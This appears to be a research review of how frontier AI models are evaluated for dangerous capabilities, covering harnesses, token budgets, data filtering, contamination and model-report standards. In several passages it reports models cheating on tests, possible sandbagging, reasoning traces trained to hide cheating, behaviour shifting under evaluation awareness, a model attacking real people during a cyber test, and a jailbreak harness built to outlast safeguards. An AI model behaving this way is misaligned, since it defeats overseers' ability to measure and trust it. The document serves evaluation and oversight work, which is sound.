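OpenAI's public *Codex Prompting Guide* explains how to adapt prompts and tools to one of the company's coding models, and points readers to the open-source code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. METR also received a private Codex set-up guide for outside assessors with GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute wants regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who know most about evaluating the model. These would cover elicitation techniques and the developer's own results. The institute can use those results to check whether its own scores are surprisingly low.

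OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline of its models in Codex. Testing a model through a bare interface could miss what an ordinary Codex user can achieve.

The guidance is easiest to use if it arrives before the evaluator chooses a set-up. The evaluator can then try the recommended harness on practice tasks, read the records of failed attempts and correct problems before the real test. The institute writes down its tasks, scoring rules and elicitation protocol before it receives the model, so staff cannot change the scoring rules after seeing the results. It leaves the final prompts and settings open so that staff can adapt them to the model.

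Evaluators also need a rule for failures that still occur in the real test. Under a procedure from METR (2024), they can sometimes fix the cause and rerun the task, patch over the problem and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. For every run that still counts as a failure, they write a summary of what happened and why. A third party can then read the transcripts and check, for example, whether the evaluators had tried to fix the same weakness on practice tasks.

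Without guidance, an evaluator has to discover all this by trial and error, which makes a false negative more likely.

### How the budget changes a score

A test may also end before the model has finished. OpenAI's playbook cites an AISI evaluation in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on cyber ranges by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. The 59% is the largest gain, not the average, and OpenAI doesn't give the underlying scores.

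AISI's own reports support the general finding. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI found that models kept making progress up to 100 million tokens. The evidence at that limit is less extensive, because AISI ran several of the models only about five times each, compared with 10 or 15 times at 10 million tokens. AISI saw the same upward trend in GPT-5.5.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a separate study with the security company Irregular, used many shorter cyber tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI described a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling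 adds just over 5 points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

A fixed token limit reduces performance most on the longest tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A time horizon is therefore hard to interpret without the token limit used to measure it.

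Using more tokens helps more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five non-cyber benchmarks with the same deliberately simple harness. The table shows the average gain when they raised the token budget above the level that published evaluations typically use. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the upper end of their range.

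| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

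The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the budget less than doubled. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, models gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times larger. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. If so, in cybersecurity a low score with a small budget is particularly weak evidence of safety.

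Reaching the token limit doesn't prove that a model needed more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that used its whole budget in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a set of cyber challenges. The model may have been using tokens without getting closer to a solution. The successful runs mostly needed less than 2.5 million tokens. Evaluators can better tell whether more tokens would help by plotting success against token budget than by counting how often a model runs out.

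When a test allows retries, the feedback the model gets should match what the real user would know. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and gave credit if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they didn't. An attacker who tries an exploit can often see whether it worked, but a novice with a written laboratory plan may not be able to tell whether the plan is good.

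A low success rate is also more worrying when retries are cheap. Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts would cost about $200 per success, which many attackers could afford.

### Choosing a set-up for the claim

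The right harness and budget depend on the purpose of the evaluation. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes between claims about how much a model can do, how it compares with another model and how well its safeguards work.

| Claim | Suitable set-up | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | The strongest realistic harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have | The guidance, budget and cost, and why the set-up is realistic |
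| Comparison | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | The shared conditions and their known limitations |
| Safeguard strength | The strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could realistically mount | The safeguards, attack strategy, harness and effort allowed |

"Ceiling" is slightly misleading, because testing can show only that a model's ability reaches at least a certain level. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.5 results as a lower bound. The playbook recommends that evaluators say so if scores are still rising at the largest budget.

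A test set-up that works well for comparing models can be a poor way to estimate the most a model can do. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks cyber time horizons, and acknowledges that this understates their ability. It keeps the limit because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon from its existing tasks. For cyber ranges, where it wants to know how far a model can get, it allows up to 100 million tokens.

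Giving every model the same token limit and harness can still skew a comparison. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low shared limit hides some of their advantage. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at several matched budgets. A shared harness may also suit one model better than another. OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents, but in its prompting guide it advises users to make significant changes if they start with prompts and tools designed for another company's model.

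The third kind of claim can require custom tooling. To test GPT-5.5's safeguards, AISI used Codex to build a harness that inserted AISI's jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there after the safeguards blocked a response. Testing individual prompts would have supported only a narrower claim about less determined attackers. But an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger, so the playbook ties the effort to a defined attacker.

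### Whether the developer's guidance weakens independence

If outside evaluators use a developer's harness and settings, the developer influences the result. The developer may also have reasons to give incomplete advice. A high score on a puzzle benchmark is good publicity, but one on a dangerous-capability test can lead to stricter safeguards or a delayed release. OpenAI's eagerness to correct its ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore little evidence of how forthcoming developers will be when better elicitation would make a model look more dangerous.

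Evaluators already rely on developers when they try to draw out a model's full ability. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, many of its checks against underestimating the model depended on assurances from OpenAI, including one that METR had not missed any elicitation techniques.

Evaluators are best protected when they use the developer's guidance and also try their own harness. For a claim about what a model can do, they can then take the stronger valid result, after checking that each success is genuine. This way, they can find abilities they would have missed without the guidance, and still count successes they achieved another way if the guidance is poor. METR, for example, has its own harness, and AISI's work on GPT-5.5's safeguards shows that outsiders can build an effective attack with a developer's tool.

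Comparisons between models need more caution, because using each model's best result may reward the company that gave the most help. ARC Prize defended its standard harness to OpenAI by arguing that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. ARC Prize now labels and reports results from both kinds of harness separately, so readers can see how a model performs under common conditions and how much it gains from its developer's features.

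Using two harnesses takes more time and money, which is a serious drawback when an evaluator has only a week or two. An evaluator's own harness also cannot replace every feature that the developer controls. ARC Prize cannot read Astra's private reasoning, so it could preserve that reasoning between moves only through OpenAI's interface. If a developer doesn't offer such a feature to outside evaluators, or doesn't tell them about it, they may not be able to build a substitute.

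## What training data and training methods reveal about a test result

A strong harness and a large budget can draw out only what a model has learned. If the model still scores low, it may never have learned the subject, later training may have hidden the knowledge, or the model may be deliberately underperforming. The developer's training records help an evaluator work out which explanation is right.

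### What the training data suggests

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Charnock and colleagues list facts about this data, including how common dual-use material is in each language and medium. Knowing this can help an evaluator choose tests. If a developer filtered English text carefully but did little about Russian or Chinese, an evaluator could ask the same virology questions in those languages. If the filters read only text, diagrams of laboratory procedures may have got through, and questions with images deserve more attention.

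If the documentation lists subjects that the developer excluded from the training data, the evaluator can check whether the model scores low on them, as expected. If it scores high, either the filter failed or the model worked out the answers from related science that the developer left in.

Developers have published little about how they filter training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. The researchers published these details for their own filtering experiment.

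### An experiment on filtering hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained one on all the data and the others on filtered versions. The filter began with a list of 6,178 scientific terms that an AI model had extracted from papers related to biological threats, and it flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

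The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The milder versions used a small classifier to screen some or all of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Even the most computationally demanding version increased training computation by less than 1%.

To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

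| Filter | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, plus classifier in the last stage of pretraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Term list plus classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering barely lowered the models' general scores. When the filtered models rated answers separately, they did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they still scored well above 25%, so either they had kept some knowledge or they were still using clues from the options.

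The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on threat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. In earlier studies, those safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps.

The paper notes that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone equipped to run 100 could probably run thousands more. It suggests that good training material may be harder for an attacker to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

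### From the filter to the finished model

When a developer reports that its filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, an evaluator needs to ask how the developer measured this. O'Brien and colleagues' term list caught 98% of the threat-related documents in a labelled test set, but all the web pages in that set came from documents the list had already flagged. The 98% figure therefore doesn't measure how many hazardous web pages the list missed.

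To find the documents the filter missed, someone has to read a very large sample of what it kept. The strictest filter kept about 375 million documents from the main stage of pretraining. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and found nothing hazardous. With 95% confidence, the hazardous share would then be below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows for more than 110,000 hazardous documents, over four times the 24,453 papers in the threat-related collection behind the filter.

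The researchers built their term list from the same collection of papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. The low scores show that the filter removed much of what the test covers, but the filter may work less well on hazards the test leaves out. An outside evaluator can check this by writing questions from other material.

A filtered model can also use knowledge it finds elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the abstract first. An evaluator should therefore test a filtered model with web search if its users will have web search. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model may add little to the danger, because a person could use the search tool directly. That argument seems weaker for an agent that can find and combine hundreds of papers by itself.

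Later training can raise the test score of a model whose pretraining data was filtered. For example, a developer might remove virology papers from pretraining and then fine-tune the model on biology problems to make it more useful to scientists. Filtered models often did better on the test even when the researchers fine-tuned them on deliberately false documents about biological threats. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

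How well these results carry over to frontier models is uncertain. The models in the experiment were small, handled only text and had no training as assistants. A frontier model might infer a missing fact from related knowledge, and the paper calls for experiments with larger models. It also predicts that filtering will work better for precise facts than for general tendencies, because other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. Even a well-documented filter is therefore much stronger evidence of what a model knows than of how it will behave.

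### When the test is in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data or within the model's reach during the test. Its effect on a score is easy to calculate if the developer knows how much leaked. Suppose a share *c* of the questions leaked into training, the model gets all of those right, and it answers the others correctly at its true rate, *a*. The observed score is then

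*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*, so *a* = (*s* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test and correctly answers every question that leaked into its training data. If 10% of the questions leaked, it scored about 67% on the rest. If 40% leaked, it scored 50% on the rest. An evaluator whose threshold for concern is 60% would reach opposite conclusions in the two cases.

The developer can estimate *c* by searching its training data for passages from the test. This gives a minimum, because the search can miss translations, paraphrases and online discussions of the answers.

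A model's knowledge cut-off date is sometimes enough to judge whether it is likely to have memorized a test's questions. One of the three models that O'Brien and colleagues used to find guessable questions had a reported cut-off of December 2023, and WMDP-Bio came out in March 2024, so the model's correct guesses were unlikely to come from memory of the published questions. But a cut-off date may describe only pretraining, so an evaluator also needs the dates of any later training data.

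Evaluators without such records can write their own tasks and keep them private. OpenAI recommends this, along with checking whether a model reproduces details of a task before solving it. For example, an evaluator could give the model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. If the model reproduces the exact made-up quantities from the second half, it has almost certainly seen the question. Failing to do so is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

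A much lower score on new private questions than on old public ones suggests contamination, provided that people find both sets equally hard.

Training records don't show whether the answer is available in the test environment, for example in the history of a code repository that already contains the correct fix. Evaluators have to check the transcripts for this and for the kind of cheating that METR (2026) found in GPT-5.6 Sol. Such cheating also inflated METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, which fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers identified the successes that came from exploiting faults in the tests.

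### Whether training removed an ability or hid it

A developer can leave hazardous material in the pretraining data and train the model afterwards not to use it. Refusal training is the familiar method, and evaluators can usually recognise a refusal. Circuit breaking changes how the model processes hazardous text internally, scrambling the information needed for an answer. It is harder to spot because the model may answer badly instead of refusing, which looks like a lack of knowledge.

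O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering. In ordinary tests, both methods gave similarly low scores on threat-related biology. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. A customer who fine-tuned a circuit-broken model for an innocent purpose could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

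An evaluator who knows that the developer suppressed an ability can ask for a version from before the suppression, or fine-tune the model briefly and test it again. The hidden ability matters more when outsiders can change the model. Suppression therefore offers much less protection if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if someone steals them, than if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it.

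Developers can combine data filtering with circuit breaking. Models with both held up best across the range of attacks and were less able to use hazardous information given in the prompt. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and also gave it a passage containing the answer.

### Whether training shaped the reasoning trace

Evaluators read reasoning traces to find out why a model failed. A trace may show that the model misunderstood the task, recognised a published question or decided not to help. How much evaluators can rely on a trace depends partly on whether the developer rewarded the model for producing traces that looked acceptable.

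If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning trace mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The penalty alone doesn't distinguish between the two, so training may remove mentions of cheating without reducing the cheating itself. Training that rewards only the final answer influences the trace less directly, but may still change it because the same model writes both the trace and the answer.

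Training can make a clean trace much weaker evidence that a model is not sandbagging. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and that a sandbagging model would reveal this in 80% of its traces. One clean trace then lowers the chance to about 2%. If training has reduced the 80% to 20%, one clean trace lowers the chance only to about 8%. In either case, a trace in which the model plans to fail on purpose is still strong evidence of sandbagging. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether any part of the reward depended on the trace, and whether the people or models that graded the answers could see it.

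A reasoning trace can mislead even if nobody trained it to look acceptable. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The model's written belief that "this is only a test" may therefore be a poor explanation of its actions.

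Astra's ability to control its written reasoning is part of a wider trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a model misbehaving were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Training compute as a check on the score

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Models trained with more of it generally perform better, so evaluators can use earlier models to predict roughly what a new one should score. Suppose a developer's last two models used 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations and scored 30% and 45% on a cyber test. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations should score about 60%. A score of 40% would suggest a poor test set-up, suppression or sandbagging, while 85% would suggest contamination, special training or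 a real advance.

The prediction is only as reliable as the trend it is based on. Two earlier models are too few to show how much scores normally vary, and a developer can improve a model by using better data or by training it on a stronger model's answers. An evaluator therefore needs the developer's scores for several earlier models and the amount of compute used in each stage of training.

O'Brien and colleagues' experiment shows why compute figures need to come with information about the training data. All their models had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² operations per model. Based on compute alone, an evaluator would have predicted the same biology score for every model, but the strictest data filter lowered scores by 8 to 12 points, depending on the test. An evaluator who knew the compute but not the filter might have suspected sandbagging.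 Successful filtering should produce a low score in one hazardous subject and normal scores elsewhere, but selective sandbagging could produce the same pattern.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can show up as a score below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A model that gets only 10 right is about 3.5 standard deviations below chance, so it can probably identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. But a model that deliberately scored about 25, or just below the developer's capability threshold, would look like a less capable model answering as well as it could.

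Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to fail by creating a situation in which high scores might lead the developer to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered 100% of the questions correctly on two versions of one test and scored 99.6% on another. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning traces that the model suspected an alignment evaluation (a test of its intentions) in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples.

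The scores fit either a model that doesn't sandbag or one that would sandbag in real use but recognised that it was being tested. The difference between 52% and 0% suggests that the artificial incentive revealed the test, so making the incentive more explicit might make the problem worse.

If the 52% applies to each test, GPT-5.5 also answered almost every question correctly in the other 48% of samples, where its traces showed weak signs of suspicion or none. This is some evidence against the idea that it sandbags whenever it doesn't suspect a test. But the argument depends on the traces recording the model's suspicions, and Mythos Preview's traces did not always do so. Evaluators therefore need to know how the developer trained the traces.

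Research cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a small number of examples is a particularly effective way to bring out hidden abilities. If a model's score rises sharply after such training, it probably had most of the ability already. The evaluator still can't tell from the rise alone whether the model was sandbagging or the developer had suppressed the ability, so a record of any suppression is useful here too. If the score doesn't rise, that is better evidence of inability than the first low score, though a different method might still bring the ability out.

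### What evaluation awareness does to a score

Signs of evaluation awareness are now very common in some tests. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Anthropic's automated audits of behaviour gave the same model a much lower score of 43% (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong). The score is lower because it measures something different: Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and counted a transcript only if it could connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The same measure gave 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Neither the 96% nor the 43% is comparable with Apollo's 52% for GPT-5.5, which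 came from reasoning traces in a test designed to tempt the model to fail.

None of these percentages shows how much awareness changed a score, or in which direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied this question at OpenAI by comparing how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests than in real use. The gaps were largest for the models that most often described the test's purpose incorrectly.

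Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were under evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured had a substantial effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than its awareness of being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so peralice calls it very tentative. The line also gave the purpose of the test, so the drop may not be due only to the model's awareness that it was being tested.

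A model's guess about the purpose of a test can also change its capability score. A model that cheats less when it suspects a test of its honesty may score lower on a coding task with exploitable faults, although its ability hasn't changed. A model that thinks a biology test is checking whether it refuses may hold back answers it could give. Evaluators can check for these effects by recording what the model thought each test was for and reporting scores separately for samples with and without signs of test awareness. cheema found little or no estimate of these effects in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Readers learn that awareness became more common, but not whether to adjust the results up or down.

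## What published model reports say about tests, and what they omit

A developer's staff can look up the settings, transcripts and failed runs behind a score. Most outsiders have only the model report, and so do many evaluators who later test the same model or its successor.

To repeat a test, an evaluator needs the questions, scoring rules and settings. Published scores also help evaluators find faults in their own set-up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide to automated tests from a group of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to try a few questions first and compare the results with the developer's scores. A large gap can mean that the company hosting the model is running a degraded copy, such as one compressed to save memory.

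Readers comparing two models' scores need to know whether the test changed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 0.59 for Opus 5 and 0.56 for Mythos 5 on a virology test. It then updated the test's software to suit newer models, which reversed the order of the two models. In September it reported 0.55 for Opus 5 and 0.59 for Mythos 5. Anthropic published both sets of scores and explained that it didn't consider the differences meaningful, so careful readers can tell that the reversal doesn't reflect a change in ability.

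Model reports also show which risks the developer did not test. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests. It held no sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and it did no dedicated expert testing on chemical weapons. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. An outside evaluator with a week might therefore learn more from testing chemistry than from asking another set of virology questions.

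Readers need the most detail when they want to judge whether the results support the developer's conclusion about risk.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how model reports should describe chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each.

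STREAM requires the information to appear in the model report itself, even if it is already published elsewhere. It grades only the reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for a badly designed test if the report lets readers see the flaws. A high STREAM score is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

The three criteria on threat relevance connect the test to a danger. The developer should name the kind of attacker, the route to harm and the ability the test measures, because a test that matters for a novice copying a known pathogen may not matter for an expert designing a new one. The developer should also give the scores that would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and state whether it chose them before running the test. Otherwise it could look at the result and then pick a threshold just above it. Finally, the developer should include a sample question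 and answer and state whether they are typical, because a sample often shows how hard a test is better than a description can.

Nine criteria concern how the test works:

- **Questions:** the number of questions, and how the developer chose them if it used only part of a longer test. An unusually hard selection would lower the score.
- **Format and scoring:** multiple-choice options can contain clues, and different scoring rules can give very different results.
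- **Answer key:** who wrote it and who checked it. A wrong answer in the key penalises a model for being right.
- **Human graders, if any:** their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, how they settled disagreements and how often they agreed. These details help readers spot biased or careless grading.
- **AI grader, if any:** which model it was, what instructions it had and how closely its grades matched those of experts. AI graders can favour answers from their own model family.

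The next three criteria cover elicitation: the model version tested, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools and budget. The harness and budget can change a score greatly, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to test models both with and without safeguards, partly because the results can be surprising. In one OpenAI model report, the version with safeguards scored higher on two tests than the version without.

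The developer should report the average score and usually the best one too, since a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. It should include a confidence interval and the number of runs, so that readers can tell a real difference from chance. It should also give results under other conditions, such as with different tools, or state that it didn't test any, which makes it harder to report only the results from the most reassuring set-up.

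Five criteria cover what a model's score is compared with. If experts took the test, readers need to know who they were, how they scored and what conditions they worked under. A claim that a model did better than experts means little if the experts came from the wrong field. If no experts took the test, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison.

The last five criteria concern the conclusion. The developer should connect its overall judgement to the evidence, state what result would prove the judgement wrong, and predict how near-future models will perform. It should also disclose whether staff disagreed about the results in any important way and how long they had to study them before release, since agreement that the model is safe is more convincing after three weeks of study than after one afternoon.

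### What three reports from spring 2025 left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them graded the report separately, then the whole group settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to challenge the grades.

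Some STREAM criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so at most 23 normally apply to one test. Each of 16 criteria had been met at least partly by at least one company on at least one test, and eight of those had been met fully. No company had even partly met any of the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusion.

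Each of the three companies could have improved its report by adopting practices that a competitor already used. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. For similar versions of the same virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no expert scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

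The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report was probably worse. But all three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have been trying to meet it.

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favored Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

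The same difference in format affected o3's results. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models the version it recommends, in which they must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden a gain of nine percentage points. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI didn't warn readers in the report that the format might matter.

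Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them. Readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for a plan, so a high score is hard to interpret. Reed and colleagues argue that one sample question, redacted if necessary, would have helped readers while keeping the rest of the test private.

### STREAM applied to a 2026 virology test

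By September 2026, OpenAI had adopted SecureBio's harder format for the virology test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as a success. The table applies the main STREAM criteria to OpenAI's description of this test. The grades are the author's reading, not an official score.

| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI provides | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and danger | Novices creating known threats, with laboratory troubleshooting as a main obstacle | Met |
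| Scores that would signal danger or safety | A threshold of 31%, about the level of an 80th-percentile expert, but not when OpenAI chose it or what score would rule out the ability | Partly met |
| Sample question | None | Not met |
| Number of questions, format and scoring | 322 questions; the model must choose every true statement and no false ones | Met |
| Source of the answers | PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the questions | Met |
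| Version tested | The name "Astra", without a checkpoint | Not met |
| Safeguards during the test | Scores with and without an adjustment for refusals, but not whether filters were on | Partly met |
| Elicitation | A general statement that OpenAI tried various methods | Not met |
| Uncertainty | No confidence interval or number of runs in the text | Not met |
| Human comparison | 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%, but not how they were recruited or how much time they had | Partly met |
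| Conclusion tied to evidence | OpenAI treats Astra as "High" capability because it passed the thresholds on three of four tests | Met |
| What would change the conclusion | Laboratory studies could, but OpenAI doesn't specify what result would be enough | Partly met |

The missing confidence interval doesn't affect OpenAI's conclusion. With 322 questions, a score of 55.78% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so it is still far above the 31% threshold. The missing details about the experts matter more. If they had little time or could not look anything up, beating them would be weaker evidence that Astra can do an expert's job.

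Anyone comparing scores across reports also needs to know how each evaluator treated refusals. The gap between OpenAI's two scores implies that Astra refused about 24 of the 322 questions. Excluding those would give a score of about 60%. SecureBio, which excludes refusals, reported 57.8% for a pre-release checkpoint with the filters off. The remaining difference could come from the checkpoint, the settings or chance, and OpenAI's description is too brief to show which.

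Anthropic uses the same expert results but sets a lower threshold, treating any score of at least 22.1% as notable. A score of 25% would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, well above both, but it is unclear which version of the model achieved this. In one part of the system card, Anthropic states that it ran all these tests on the final version, but elsewhere it reports taking several scores from an earlier helpful-only version. It also refers readers to previous system cards for details of the tests, which would count as missing information under STREAM.

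### Checks that a score means what it seems to mean

A score can be misleading even when the report describes the test completely. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators lists cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging as problems to check for. The report should explain how evaluators looked for each problem, what they found and how they adjusted the result.

Cheating can change a result enough to reverse a conclusion. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but its estimate without the cheated successes was about 6 hours. If a developer's policy required stronger safeguards at 8 hours, only the first estimate would trigger them.

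OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators show which successes they rejected and why, and how much the estimate depends on those decisions. A reader who disagrees about a borderline case can then see how much it affects the result. The estimate that excludes rejected successes may be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. If time allows, evaluators can get a better estimate by fixing the fault in the task and running it again.

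Astra's result on another biology test, which has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, refused or only partly answered 16, and got 6 wrong. Its score was 63% if the 16 count as failures and 90% if they count as successes, and the threshold was 80%. OpenAI used the higher figure. With the lower one, Astra would have passed the thresholds on two of the four tests instead of three.

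OpenAI also found signs of contamination in a cyber test in which models have to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated and built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cut-off. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws, so memory alone could not explain its perfect score on the original test.

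A broken task can raise or lower a score. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many were correct. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some earlier checkpoints had inferred that only one was correct, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

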